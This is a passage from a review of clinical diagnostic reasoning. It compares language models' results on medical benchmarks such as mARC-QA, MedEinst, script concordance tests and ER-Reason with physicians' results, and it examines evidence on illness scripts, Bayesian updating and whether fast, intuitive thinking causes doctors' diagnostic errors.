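Newer models have closed this gap. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), the same research group reported a score of 75% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 55% and consistently wrong on 25%. The questions are public, so some may have been in the newer models' training data, and the comparison group was small, with only five physicians.

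Many models still do badly on mARC-QA. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, many of them small. The models averaged 37% on mARC-QA, compared with 78% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. This rigidity therefore seems to be a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general.

Kim and colleagues attribute the errors to inflexible pattern-matching. They may be right, but that wouldn't show that the models lack scripts. Someone with a strong script for bleeding in the brain would also think of a CT scan on reading "blood thinner," and the physicians got a third of the questions wrong. The models erred by keeping the default after a fact had contradicted it. Feltovich's cardiologists needed precise knowledge of a disease to see that a case did not fit it, whereas most of the contradictions in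 mARC-QA take only common sense to notice.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept each patient case the same but replaced the correct answer option with "none of the other answers." A model that works out the diagnosis should see that it is missing and choose the new option. Matching the case to a familiar answer no longer works, because that answer is gone. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, cite this work as evidence that high multiple-choice scores can hide unreliable reasoning. They also found that newer models usually chose an option even when none was right and the models could abstain.

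A drop in accuracy after such a replacement is hard to interpret, though. Choosing "none of the other answers" requires rejecting every other option, which is a different task from recognizing the best one. A model that can produce the correct diagnosis might also avoid this option because it is rarely correct in exams.

### When one changed fact changes the diagnosis

Paired vignettes avoid this problem because they change a fact about the patient. In the chest-pain case, one version might say that the pain built up over several minutes and the other that it started at full force. A model that uses this fact should change its diagnosis between the two versions.

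*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) contains 217 such pairs about pregnancy and childhood illness. Three clinicians wrote the cases in the words of a patient or parent, such as the parent of a ten-day-old boy who refuses to eat. They then changed as few facts as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. A change might involve a symptom, its severity or timing, a risk factor, or a second illness.

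| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Changed case wrong, when original was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 27.2% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reference search | 81.6% | 65.0% | 20.3% |

The search system in the last row picks out the important details of a case and looks for medical reference text on each.

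Adewuyi and colleagues call the figure in the last column the "bias trap rate" and connect it with fixation, in which a model sticks to its first diagnosis after the facts have changed. But the rate counts every wrong answer on the changed case, including diagnoses the model hadn't given before. This matters in their results for GPT-4o, an older model. With the search system, it missed the changed versions at almost the same rate whether it had got the original case right (60 of 167, or 35.9%) or wrong (18 of 50, or 36.0%).

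GPT-4o was right on 77.0% of the original cases and 64.1% of the changed ones. If the two cases in each pair were unrelated questions, it would get both right about 49.3% of the time, which matches its actual score on pairs. That score is therefore lower than its scores on single cases mostly because two right answers are harder to get than one. GPT-4o may still have fixated on some diagnoses, but these numbers are not evidence of it.

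Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, used a better measure that counts only repeats of the original diagnosis. They used language models to generate 5,383 pairs of cases, each an original and a changed version, covering 49 diseases. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% valid. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. On the changed versions of those cases, it repeated the old diagnosis 52% of the time, found the new one 29% of the time and gave another answer 19% of the time. This is much stronger evidence of rigidity. Repeats were especially common for diseases whose symptoms overlap with those of common conditions, such as pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung) and early HIV infection.

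A low rate of repeats is not always a good sign. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the old diagnosis in 43% of such cases, fewer than GPT-5, but it made more errors of other kinds and found the new diagnosis only 29% of the time.

Neither set of pairs directly tests typicality. Script theory predicts worse results on an unusual presentation of the same disease, but in these pairs the changed case describes a different disease. Chen and colleagues also selected cases in which the right diagnosis and its closest alternative were almost equally probable, so even their original cases may not be very typical.

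### Age, sex and pregnancy

A model that ignored a patient's age and sex would diagnose poorly, but the associations between these traits and diseases can also become stereotypes. The script for aortic dissection includes the fact that the patient is more often a man, but not how much weight a doctor should give that fact.

Bayes' theorem helps to distinguish using a patient's sex as evidence from applying a stereotype. Suppose aortic dissection were twice as common among men with chest pain as among women with chest pain. Changing "man" to "woman" in a vignette should then halve the starting odds of dissection. A model that halved them would be using sex as evidence, but one that dropped dissection from its list of possible diagnoses would be applying a stereotype, even though the association is real.

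Sex should also matter less as other evidence comes in. If the scan and the symptoms had raised the odds to 1,000 to 1 for the man, the odds for an otherwise identical woman would be 500 to 1. Those are probabilities of 99.9% and 99.8%, so a model that still gave the woman a much lower probability would be making a mistake.

Another difficulty is that a model learns how common a disease is from text. Textbooks describe the typical patient, who may appear in print more often than in clinics. Medical records contain only the diagnoses doctors made. If doctors miss heart attacks in women more often than in men, the records will make heart attacks in women look rarer than they are, and a model that reproduced the records perfectly would repeat the error.

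There is little evidence on how models use risk factors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, pregnancy was the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, which is reasonable for a disorder of pregnancy. The same link could do harm if it led the model to attribute an unrelated illness to pregnancy, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test this. MamaBench changes risk factors in some of its pairs but does not score those pairs separately.

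A proper test would change one patient characteristic at a time and compare the shift in the model's probabilities with the real difference in how common the disease is. The experiments on doctors did not settle whether such shifts are too large either. Custers and colleagues showed only that a typical background raised physicians' estimates.

### What "the model has a script" can mean

The claim that language models store diseases the way doctors do is most defensible as a claim about stored associations. On this version, a model has a script for a disease if some of the findings activate an internal representation of the disease, that representation raises the probability the model assigns to other findings, and suppressing the representation removes the increase. Researchers can test each of these conditions, and any of them could turn out to be false.

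There is little direct evidence that language models store diseases the way doctors do. It comes mainly from four traced prompts in one small model, only one of which had a published suppression test, and from the organ-system categories in open models. The question-and-answer benchmarks are indirect evidence because they measure a model's answers, not what it represents. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish the reasoning a model expresses from the process that produced it, and a claim about scripts concerns that process.

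The claim also doesn't cover learning from patients. A language model gets its associations from text. It may have been trained on thousands of case reports, but it has learned only what their authors wrote down, which may not include how a gray, sweating man looks from across the room. There is also no reason to assume that its scripts lose their detail about causes with experience, as doctors' scripts seem to.

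It is also unclear whether a model that recognizes a disease is using a general outline or a particular case from its training text. The preeclampsia features respond to many different passages, which suggests a general outline, but Lindsey and colleagues did not set out to compare the two. Researchers could compare them by varying medically irrelevant details of a case, which is much easier with a model than with a doctor. They could also test the effect of typicality directly by giving models the cases that Custers and colleagues gave to doctors.

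## What does the script concordance test show about doctors and models?

If experts diagnose well because their illness scripts link findings to diseases accurately, an examiner could test those links one at a time, as the script concordance test is meant to do. The examinee reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, then judges how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. Unlike the older paper simulations, the test can't reward thoroughness, because the examinee doesn't choose what to ask.

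### One question and its score

A question about the man with chest pain might look like this:

- **Case:** A 61-year-old man with high blood pressure has had severe chest pain for an hour. His first electrocardiogram is hard to interpret.
- **If you were thinking of:** aortic dissection
- **And then you were to find:** a weaker pulse in his left arm than in his right
- **This hypothesis would become:** −2, −1, 0, +1 or +2

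In *Script Concordance Tests*, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) recommend cases that even experts could not settle with the information given. They stress that an answer of 0 means the finding has no bearing on the diagnosis, not "I don't know." A typical test has about 60 questions on 20 cases and takes an hour. It needs that many cases because of content specificity, meaning that how well someone does on one case is a poor predictor of how well they do on another.

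The test has no answer key in the usual sense. Instead, 10 to 20 experienced doctors take it separately, and their answers set the credit:

credit = panelists who chose this answer ÷ panelists who chose the most popular answer

Suppose six of ten panelists choose +1 for the question above, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. The labels in this table are those Fournier and colleagues suggest for questions about diagnosis.

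| Answer | Label | Panelists | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Very unlikely | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | Unlikely | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Neither likely nor unlikely | 1 | 0.17 |
| +1 | More likely | 6 | 1 |
| +2 | Very likely | 3 | 0.5 |

An examinee's score is the average credit per question, as a percentage. Only someone who always gives the panel's most popular answer scores 100%. A doctor whose answers varied in the same way as the panel's would average about 0.77 on this question (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17).

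### The same finding under Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem puts a number on the judgment that doctors make in the test. Suppose the doctor thinks dissection has a 20% probability before she checks the pulses, and that a weaker pulse in one arm has a likelihood ratio of 5. Finding one raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.25, a probability of about 56%.

The test doesn't specify whether a rise from 20% to 56% counts as +1 or +2. Panelists who agreed on every number could still choose different ratings, and the scoring would treat that as a difference in clinical judgment.

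The labels add another ambiguity, because "more likely" describes a change and "very likely" describes a level. A likelihood ratio of 5 raises a probability of 1% to about 5%, and one of 90% to about 98%. An examinee who thinks the question is about the change should give a positive answer in both cases. One who thinks it is about the resulting probability could reasonably answer "very unlikely" in the first case and "very likely" in the second.

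### Is agreement with experts the same as good reasoning?

An answer can match the panel and still be wrong. If most panelists overrate the importance of a weak pulse, an examinee who knows the true likelihood ratio will lose marks. The scoring can also reward contradictory answers. If five panelists chose +1 and five chose −1, both answers would earn full credit and 0 would earn nothing.

Fournier and colleagues regard some disagreement as a strength. They report that experienced and inexperienced examinees are easier to tell apart on questions where the panel's answers vary than on questions where everyone agrees, although very wide disagreement is just noise. They also argue that many real situations have more than one defensible answer. This argument is convincing for questions about treatment, where two good doctors may weigh a risk differently, but less so for diagnosis. How much more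 common a weak pulse is in dissection is a matter of fact, even if nobody on the panel knows the figure.

The scoring also favors cautious answers, according to Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*. Answers at the ends of the scale earn less credit on average than answers near the middle, partly because of how test writers select questions. If they prefer questions that divide the panel, they will keep few on which nearly everyone chose +2. In a test that Lineberry and colleagues reanalyzed, examinees could have raised their scores drastically by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who used the scale as intended.

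That test had only eight panelists, while Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 for important exams. On three tests with at least 15 panelists, answering 0 to every question would have scored below the average examinee but well above random guessing. The flaw is therefore real, but its importance depends on the test.

Lineberry and colleagues also objected to the evidence that the scores are reliable. Most studies had checked whether the questions in a test gave consistent results with each other, but not whether a different panel would have produced different scores or whether the same examinee would score the same on another day. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* notes that Lineberry and colleagues recommend a three-point scale, which would at least remove the unclear boundary between +1 and +2.

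The main evidence in the test's favor is that scores rise with training. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) tested 155 people and kept 70 of the 90 questions. Medical students averaged 51.6%, residents 71.2% and specialists 76.7%. The difference was much smaller in *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, where students averaged 64.9% and general practitioners 70.4%, though there were only 13 general practitioners.

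Defenders of the test can also point to the reasons examinees give. Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, asked 209 medical students to explain each answer in writing. The students' reasons agreed with the expert panel's for over 99% of the answers that earned credit, and were faulty for 99% of the answers that earned none.

These results make it unlikely that good scores come mostly from luck or from tricks with the scale, but they do not show that the panel is right. We would expect scores to rise whether doctors learn what findings mean or learn to answer as their colleagues do. Wan and colleagues judged the students' reasons by comparison with the experts, so an error the experts shared would have passed as good reasoning.

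### Language models take the test

In 2025 Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues published a comparison of doctors and language models in the journal *NEJM AI*. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarizes the study. The study tested ten models on 750 questions from ten sets, covering several specialties. The human results came from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians.

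| Model | Reasoning model? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 67.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | No | 63.9% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% |

These scores are much lower than models usually get on multiple-choice medical exams. The reasoning models matched or beat students on several of the ten sets but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. The specialists Lambert and colleagues tested averaged only 76.7% on questions from their own field, so o3's score of 67.8% is closer to expert level than it might seem.

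Compared with the experts, the models also chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, about 30% of the questions contained a finding that should not change the diagnosis, and the models treated such findings as significant about 90% of the time.

This habit could explain a large part of the models' lost marks. If 30% of the questions contain an irrelevant finding and a model misjudges 90% of those, it gets 27% of the test wrong. It would lose 27 percentage points if those answers earned no credit. The actual loss must be smaller, because some panelists will have thought the finding mattered a little.

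This result is also more worrying than a low score. In the chest-pain case, a model that treats every new fact as important might become more confident of a heart attack after learning that the man's father wore glasses. A doctor reading its explanation would see a list of findings that all seem to support that diagnosis.

### Did training in reasoning make the models overconfident?

McCoy told The Gateway that the newer and more powerful reasoning models were especially bad at ignoring irrelevant findings. One explanation is that training a model to reason step by step teaches it to treat every fact as significant. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) states that some improvements meant to help models reason made their overconfidence worse. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest, based on McCoy's results, that this kind of training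 may encourage models to commit prematurely.

The idea looked more plausible in an earlier preprint by McCoy's team, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, which tested only four models. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%, and o1-preview, the only reasoning model, scored 58.5%. Even then the pattern was not clear, because the other two non-reasoning models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 58.8% and 54.4%.

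In the published study, the reasoning model o3 scored highest. It beat o1-preview, a reasoning model from the same company, by 9.6 percentage points, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, beat o1-preview by 5.7. o3's high score doesn't rule out overconfidence, since it could have chosen extreme ratings too often and made up for it by knowing more medicine. But the scores alone don't support the claim that training in reasoning makes models worse at this test, because the models also differ in size, training data and much else.

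The overuse of −2 and +2 is better evidence, but it could reflect how the models interpret the scale. For the finding that raised the probability of dissection from 20% to 56%, one model might answer +1 and another +2, even if both had calculated the same probability. The doctors and students who take these tests tend to avoid the extremes, and there is no particular reason to expect models to do the same.

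The same applies, to a lesser extent, to the irrelevant findings. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise a 20% probability to 23%. Most doctors would probably call that no change, while someone who read the question literally would answer +1. But literal reading cannot easily explain a rate of 90% unless nearly all the "irrelevant" findings were slightly informative, and it cannot explain strong answers to such questions.

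The panel scoring may also explain some of the low scores. If extreme answers earn less credit on average, a model that chooses them often will score poorly even when its reasoning is good. But the scoring can't explain how often the models chose the extremes, because that count doesn't depend on credit.

Researchers could test how much of the problem comes from the scale by asking the models for a probability before and after each finding. They could then divide the odds after the finding by the odds before it to get the likelihood ratio the model used, and compare that with published figures for the same finding. A model that answered +2 but used a likelihood ratio close to the published one would be reading the scale differently from the panel, not overreacting to the evidence.

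Some of the models McCoy's team tested probably overreacted to irrelevant findings, but it is unclear whether training in reasoning was the cause.

### Testing the same model with and without reasoning

A newer benchmark, *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, including McCoy, 2025), comes closer to isolating the effect of step-by-step reasoning. It collects 25,174 notes on 3,437 emergency patients at one academic hospital. An emergency physician used the notes to write 194 cases, each with three to five possible diagnoses. At each step, the model receives one new piece of evidence about one of the diagnoses, rates its effect on that diagnosis from −2 to +2 and ranks the whole list again. The cases have 787 steps in total.

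This design avoids some of the older test's problems. The instructions define +2 as evidence that "strongly increases the likelihood" of the diagnosis, so the scale clearly asks about change. Two physicians rated each step, a third settled their disagreements, and the result was a single reference answer instead of a range of partly correct ones. The researchers then measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

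agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement grows with the distance between the two answers, so answering −2 when the physicians chose +2 counts four times as much as answering +1. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1. A model that used the trick Lineberry and colleagues described, answering 0 every time, would score exactly 0, because its observed disagreement would equal the disagreement expected by chance.

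Mehandru and colleagues also used only three physicians, far fewer than the 15 that Fournier and colleagues recommend. The two who rated the cases independently gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time. Fournier and colleagues also advise against following one case through successive stages, because a mistake at one stage can affect later answers. Mehandru and colleagues did so because real evidence arrives in stages.

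They ran two models with and without a chain of thought:

| Model | Agreement on each update | Agreement on ranking | Non-zero updates | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.677 | 0.646 | 354 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.676 | 0.638 | 323 | 70.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.662 | 0.636 | 418 | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.652 | 0.591 | 737 | 64.2% |

Thinking made no significant difference to GPT-5.2 on either measure of agreement. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly worse at ranking the diagnoses, though not at naming the final one. When thinking, Claude gave far more non-zero updates, but GPT-5.2 gave slightly fewer. This is evidence against the idea that step-by-step reasoning generally leads models to treat every finding as relevant.

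Even Claude's result is hard to interpret. The extra updates may not have been overreactions, since its agreement with the physicians on each update barely fell. The counts also don't separate +1 from +2. Claude did become less consistent with thinking. The direction of its updates matched the change in its own rankings 87.4% of the time, compared with 97.1% without thinking.

This comparison also can't show how being trained to write chains of thought affects a model, because turning off the chain of thought does not undo whatever the model learned from that training. The results are still evidence that reasoning at length is not generally harmful on these cases.

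### Where do the models go wrong?

Mehandru and colleagues argue that the models have trouble revising their beliefs, and that their weakness is not only a lack of knowledge. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they also gave the models a physician's one-sentence reason for each step. GPT-5.2's agreement with the physicians rose from 0.677 to 0.795, and the other models improved as well. But some of the reasons nearly stated the answer. In one, the physician wrote that a clot in the lung does not usually cause a tender abdomen, "making it the least likely diagnosis." Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons may have helped partly by directing the models' attention.

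They also gave the models all the evidence for a case at once and asked only for the diagnosis. Seven of the eight models were right more often when they worked through the evidence step by step. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 61.3% with everything at once and 69.6% in steps. This suggests that revising beliefs is not the models' main weakness, since one would then expect the steps to lower their scores. However, the models gave a short reason at each step but no explanation when they saw everything at once, and writing those reasons may have helped.

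Accuracy did fall as cases went on. GPT-5.2 Thinking ranked the right diagnosis first in 73.7% of cases after the first piece of evidence and in 69.2% after the fifth. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, fell from 68.0% to 43.6%. Mehandru and colleagues attribute the decline to early errors carrying forward. Those errors may explain part of the decline, but only 78 of the 194 cases had a fifth step, and cases with more diagnoses to consider are probably harder.

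The most direct comparison with doctors uses the final ranking of the diagnoses. The two emergency physicians' rankings correlated at 0.766 with each other, while the best model's ranking correlated at 0.634 with the one the physicians agreed on. Even the best model therefore matched the physicians less closely than they matched each other. In one published example, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right final diagnosis after updating in the wrong direction, an error that a test of final answers would have missed.

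### Results for newer models

It is unclear how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do on McCoy's questions. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) still includes them among the tests on which a model may do poorly after mastering multiple-choice exams, but it gives no new scores. In May 2026 the ARISE Network's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* listed its version of the test as "coming soon." Newer models caught up with physicians on mARC-QA within about a year, so scores from 2025 are a poor guide to current ability.

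*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) suggests that models still have problems with updating. The study used the records of intensive-care patients and measured the error in the models' predictions, so it did not need a panel. It compared predictions made with and without an earlier judgment in view. When the earlier judgment changed a model's estimate, it made the estimate worse more often than better.

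The models also responded more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to equally large signs of improvement. At least for moderate and strong evidence, this difference remained after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for the fact that a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall. Changing the prompt did not make the models update their estimates reliably.

In another experiment, researchers kept the current evidence the same and changed only the earlier estimate of risk. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the models' new estimates by 26.2 percentage points. This may be reasonable, because Bayes' theorem also gives weight to the starting probability. With a likelihood ratio of 5, a starting probability of 10% rises to 36% and one of 90% rises to 98%, a difference of 62 points. Using the earlier estimate makes sense if it reflects information the model can no longer see,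 but it counts the same evidence twice if the estimate came from the records the model is now reading.

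## Does fast, intuitive thinking cause diagnostic errors?

The resident in the chest-pain example settled on a heart attack as soon as he saw the man's color. He was wrong, possibly because he decided so quickly. In dual-process theory, the explanation would be that System 1 (the fast, automatic mode) supplied a diagnosis and System 2 (the slow, deliberate mode) never checked it. Doctors who accept this explanation tend to advise each other to slow down. Medical educators have argued for more than a decade about whether that advice works, and some have tested it.

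### The case against intuition

Pat Croskerry, a professor of emergency medicine at Dalhousie University in Canada, gave an influential version of this explanation. In *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning* (2009), Croskerry wanted to explain why 20% to 40% of autopsies contradict the diagnosis doctors made while the patient was alive.

In his model, a doctor who recognizes the patient's symptoms responds with System 1, without deliberate effort. If she doesn't recognize them, or finds them ambiguous, she uses System 2 to work through the possibilities. Either system can override the other. For example, a doctor might think of shingles at the first sight of a rash, then notice that the rash crosses the midline of the body, which is unusual for shingles, and reconsider. System 1 overrides System 2 when she knows a sound rule for estimating the risk of a lung clot but follows her feeling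 about the patient instead. Practice also moves work from System 2 to System 1, so a student who puzzles over a first case of shingles eventually recognizes the disease on sight.

Croskerry's comparison of the two modes lists errors as "relatively common" in System 1 and "rare" in System 2, though he does not think that intuition usually fails. He expects intuition to miss patients who lack the usual signs, and cites a study of acute coronary syndrome in which diagnostic errors were ten times as common in patients without chest pain. He also thinks that tired or distracted doctors check their first impressions less carefully.

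The figure for patients without chest pain is weaker evidence than it looks, because these patients lack the most informative symptom and are harder to diagnose by any method.

Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) argue in *Cognitive debiasing 1* that most biases, or systematic errors of judgment, arise in System 1, and that only System 2 can correct them once they occur. Their remedy, debiasing, is for the doctor to step back from her first impression and examine it deliberately. They concede that System 2 can err too, as when a doctor carefully applies a bad rule, and that good diagnosis usually mixes both modes. They describe the evidence that bias causes diagnostic errors as still scarce, though they think research in other fields justifies the concern.

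Croskerry and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old man who came to a clinic near closing time with constipation, back pain and tingling legs. The physician prescribed a stronger laxative. That night the man could not urinate, and emergency doctors found something pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine. He needed surgery at once. Croskerry and colleagues attribute the first physician's error to several biases, including premature closure, and mention fatigue as a possible cause. But they acknowledge that nobody can tell from such an account which mode of thinking the physician was using.

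### The case for missing knowledge

Geoffrey Norman, a McMaster University researcher who ran several of the earlier experiments on remembered cases, is the most persistent critic of this view. In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (2024), Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues accept that doctors think in both fast and slow ways, but argue that both produce errors. They think these errors happen because the doctor lacks access to the right knowledge, not because her thinking goes wrong.

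A related paper, *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024), compares thinking to an engine and knowledge to its fuel, and attributes diagnostic errors to gaps in knowledge. The knowledge it means is mainly what a doctor learns from seeing thousands of patients, rather than from textbooks, and it lets her think of the right disease early.

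Slow thinking can also fail. A doctor weighing a dozen findings against five diseases can easily overload her working memory and lose track, and she can't deduce a disease she has never learned about. On this view, a physician who had seen several patients with compressed spinal nerves would probably have remembered them when the man mentioned his legs, however late it was, while one who had never heard of the condition could have thought about him all evening without reaching the diagnosis.

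Croskerry's and Norman's positions are closer than they sometimes appear. Sílvia Mamede, who ran many of the experiments on reflection, has written papers with both of them. "Lack of access" to knowledge can also mean failing to remember something as well as never having learned it. The resident who diagnosed the heart attack surely knew what an aortic dissection was. Croskerry could say that the resident failed to check his first impression, and Norman could say that the right knowledge did not come to mind, but they may be describing the same event.

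Croskerry and Norman disagree more clearly about how to reduce errors. On Croskerry's view, doctors should make fewer errors when they think more deliberately or learn to spot their biases. Norman's view implies that neither should help much unless it brings relevant knowledge to mind, and that experience should help a lot.

### Are quick diagnoses less accurate?

The simplest test is to time doctors as they diagnose cases. In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) timed 75 Canadian medical graduates, who had just taken a national licensing exam, as they diagnosed 25 written cases. Faster answers were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.54 between time and accuracy.

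This seems to contradict the idea that fast thinking causes errors. But people also answer quickly when a question is easy. Suppose doctors give 200 answers, half of them to easy cases and half to hard ones:

| | Fast answers | Slow answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90 answers, 90% correct | 10 answers, 100% correct |
| Hard cases | 10 answers, 30% correct | 90 answers, 40% correct |
| All cases | 100 answers, 84% correct | 100 answers, 46% correct |

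Slow answers are ten percentage points more accurate than fast ones on both easy and hard cases. Fast answers are still far more accurate overall, because nearly all of them are answers to easy cases. If the extra time is what makes slow answers more accurate, then slowing down would help despite these totals, since doctors would get 70% right by answering every case slowly and 60% by answering every case quickly.

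Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The difficulty of the case is a confounder, meaning it affects both how long the doctor takes and whether she is right.

Differences between cases can't fully explain what Sherbino and colleagues found, because faster answers were also more accurate within 23 of the 25 cases, where everyone had read the same text. The overall relationship also remained after they adjusted for exam scores. But a case that is easy for one doctor can be hard for another, and in 19 of the 25 cases, participants with more experience of the disease were more accurate. The same reversal could therefore happen within a single case if the rows of the table were "doctors who have seen this disease" and "doctors who have not."

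Another possibility is that quick doctors are better doctors. A later experiment avoided this problem by comparing each doctor's right answers with the same doctor's wrong ones. 117 internal medicine residents at two Dutch hospitals and one American hospital each diagnosed eight written cases. They were about 14 seconds faster, on average, when they were right.

The researchers doubted that difficulty could fully explain this gap, because the residents seemed to be poor judges of their own performance. A resident's average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy. But that result compares residents with one another. Across the cases each resident answered, residents were more confident when they were right, and they rated those cases as less complex, as we would expect if they were quick on the cases they found easy.

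Researchers can control for differences between cases by comparing answers to the same case, and for differences between doctors by comparing answers from the same doctor. Neither comparison controls for how well a doctor's knowledge fits a particular case.

In contrast, when Mamede, Hautz and colleagues gave eight difficult cases to 167 physicians in Switzerland for *Think Twice*, those who took longer over their first diagnoses tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.23. Speed is unlikely to have one fixed effect on accuracy if the correlation between time and accuracy is clearly negative in one study and positive in another. At most, these studies show that a quick diagnosis is often a good one, and that the time a doctor took is a poor guide to whether she was wrong.

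### Telling doctors to hurry or slow down

Experimenters can avoid the confounding by choosing which doctors work quickly. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues gave 20 internal medicine cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools (*The etiology of diagnostic errors*, 2014). They told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 others to be careful, thorough and reflective.

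The careful group spent 89 seconds per case, about 30% longer than the quick group's 69. It was right 45.0% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the quick group, and the difference was not significant. In both groups, wrong answers took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones. If the extra time had caused the errors, the careful group should have done worse. It seems more likely that the residents took longer over cases they were going to get wrong anyway.

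In this experiment, the quick group took part in 2010 and the careful group in 2011, so the groups might have differed in other ways. In *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) instead randomly assigned 152 residents and 46 emergency physicians to the two kinds of instruction. They tested them on 20 written cases and interrupted some of the cases with sights or sounds.

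Participants told to hurry took 55 seconds per case, compared with 73 seconds for the others, and interruptions added about 8 seconds. Neither hurrying nor interruptions affected accuracy, but experience did. The emergency physicians were faster than the residents and were right 71% of the time, compared with 43% for the residents.

That gap of 28 percentage points is what Norman's position predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that faster doctors make more mistakes. It doesn't refute Croskerry, because practice also improves intuition in his model.

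Both experiments could have missed a small benefit from slowing down. By a rough calculation, the comparison by Norman and colleagues has a margin of error of at least three percentage points from chance alone. Its result therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a gain of two or three points is still possible.

Severe time pressure does seem to cause diagnostic errors. ALQahtani, Rotgans and Mamede (2016), in *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, found that internal medicine residents made more errors on written cases under time pressure, especially on difficult ones. The experimenters kept telling the residents under time pressure that they were falling behind, which is much harsher than asking someone to be quick. The reminders may have made them anxious as well as hurried, and anxiety could impair diagnosis by itself. The result still suggests that doctors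 need a minimum amount of time, and more for hard cases.

Doctors can often spot an abnormal image in a fraction of a second. In a study of heart tracings and chest X-rays that Pelaccia and colleagues describe, extending the viewing time from 175 milliseconds to one second improved accuracy only slightly. In a second study, doctors diagnosed images they had seen for between 1 and 20 seconds. Longer viewing helped them detect slightly more real problems, but it also led them to report more problems that weren't there. Their overall accuracy hardly changed between 5 and 20 seconds. These results may not apply to a patient with a long history, which takes more than a few seconds to hear.

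In *Deciding about fast and slow decisions* (2014), Croskerry, Petrie and colleagues object to using speed as a measure of intuition. They point out that intuition is usually fast and analysis usually slow, but that speed alone does not distinguish them. They add that most medical decisions do not depend on very short response times, and that experiments that isolate one factor can become too artificial to be very informative about practice. They think how typical the patient's symptoms are matters more for accuracy.

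The objection about speed is a good one, because a resident who spends 69 seconds reading and diagnosing a case has time for some deliberate thought. The "quick" group was therefore not using intuition alone, and the careful group may have spent its extra 20 seconds rereading instead of analyzing. This makes the experiments weak evidence on whether System 1 thinking produces more errors than System 2 thinking. They are much better evidence on the effect of telling residents to slow down, because the experimenters gave almost the same instruction.

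### What a second look achieves

Researchers can ask doctors to reconsider a diagnosis they have already made, instead of asking them to be careful from the start. In one experiment, 47 residents at McMaster diagnosed 16 written cases, then reviewed them all and could change any answer. During the review, about half the residents could reread the whole case, while the others saw only the main complaint and a photograph of the patient.

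The residents changed just 60 of 745 diagnoses, or 8%. The number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 309 to 322. Residents were more likely to change a wrong diagnosis than a right one, so they had some sense of where they had gone wrong, but they didn't change most of their wrong diagnoses. Those who could reread the case changed more answers but were no more accurate.

The result was somewhat better in a real exam. Hess, Lipner and colleagues (2014), in *Blink or Think*, studied the keystrokes of 500 residents who took the American certification exam in internal medicine. They changed their answers on 12% of the 80 diagnosis questions, and changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as changes from right to wrong.

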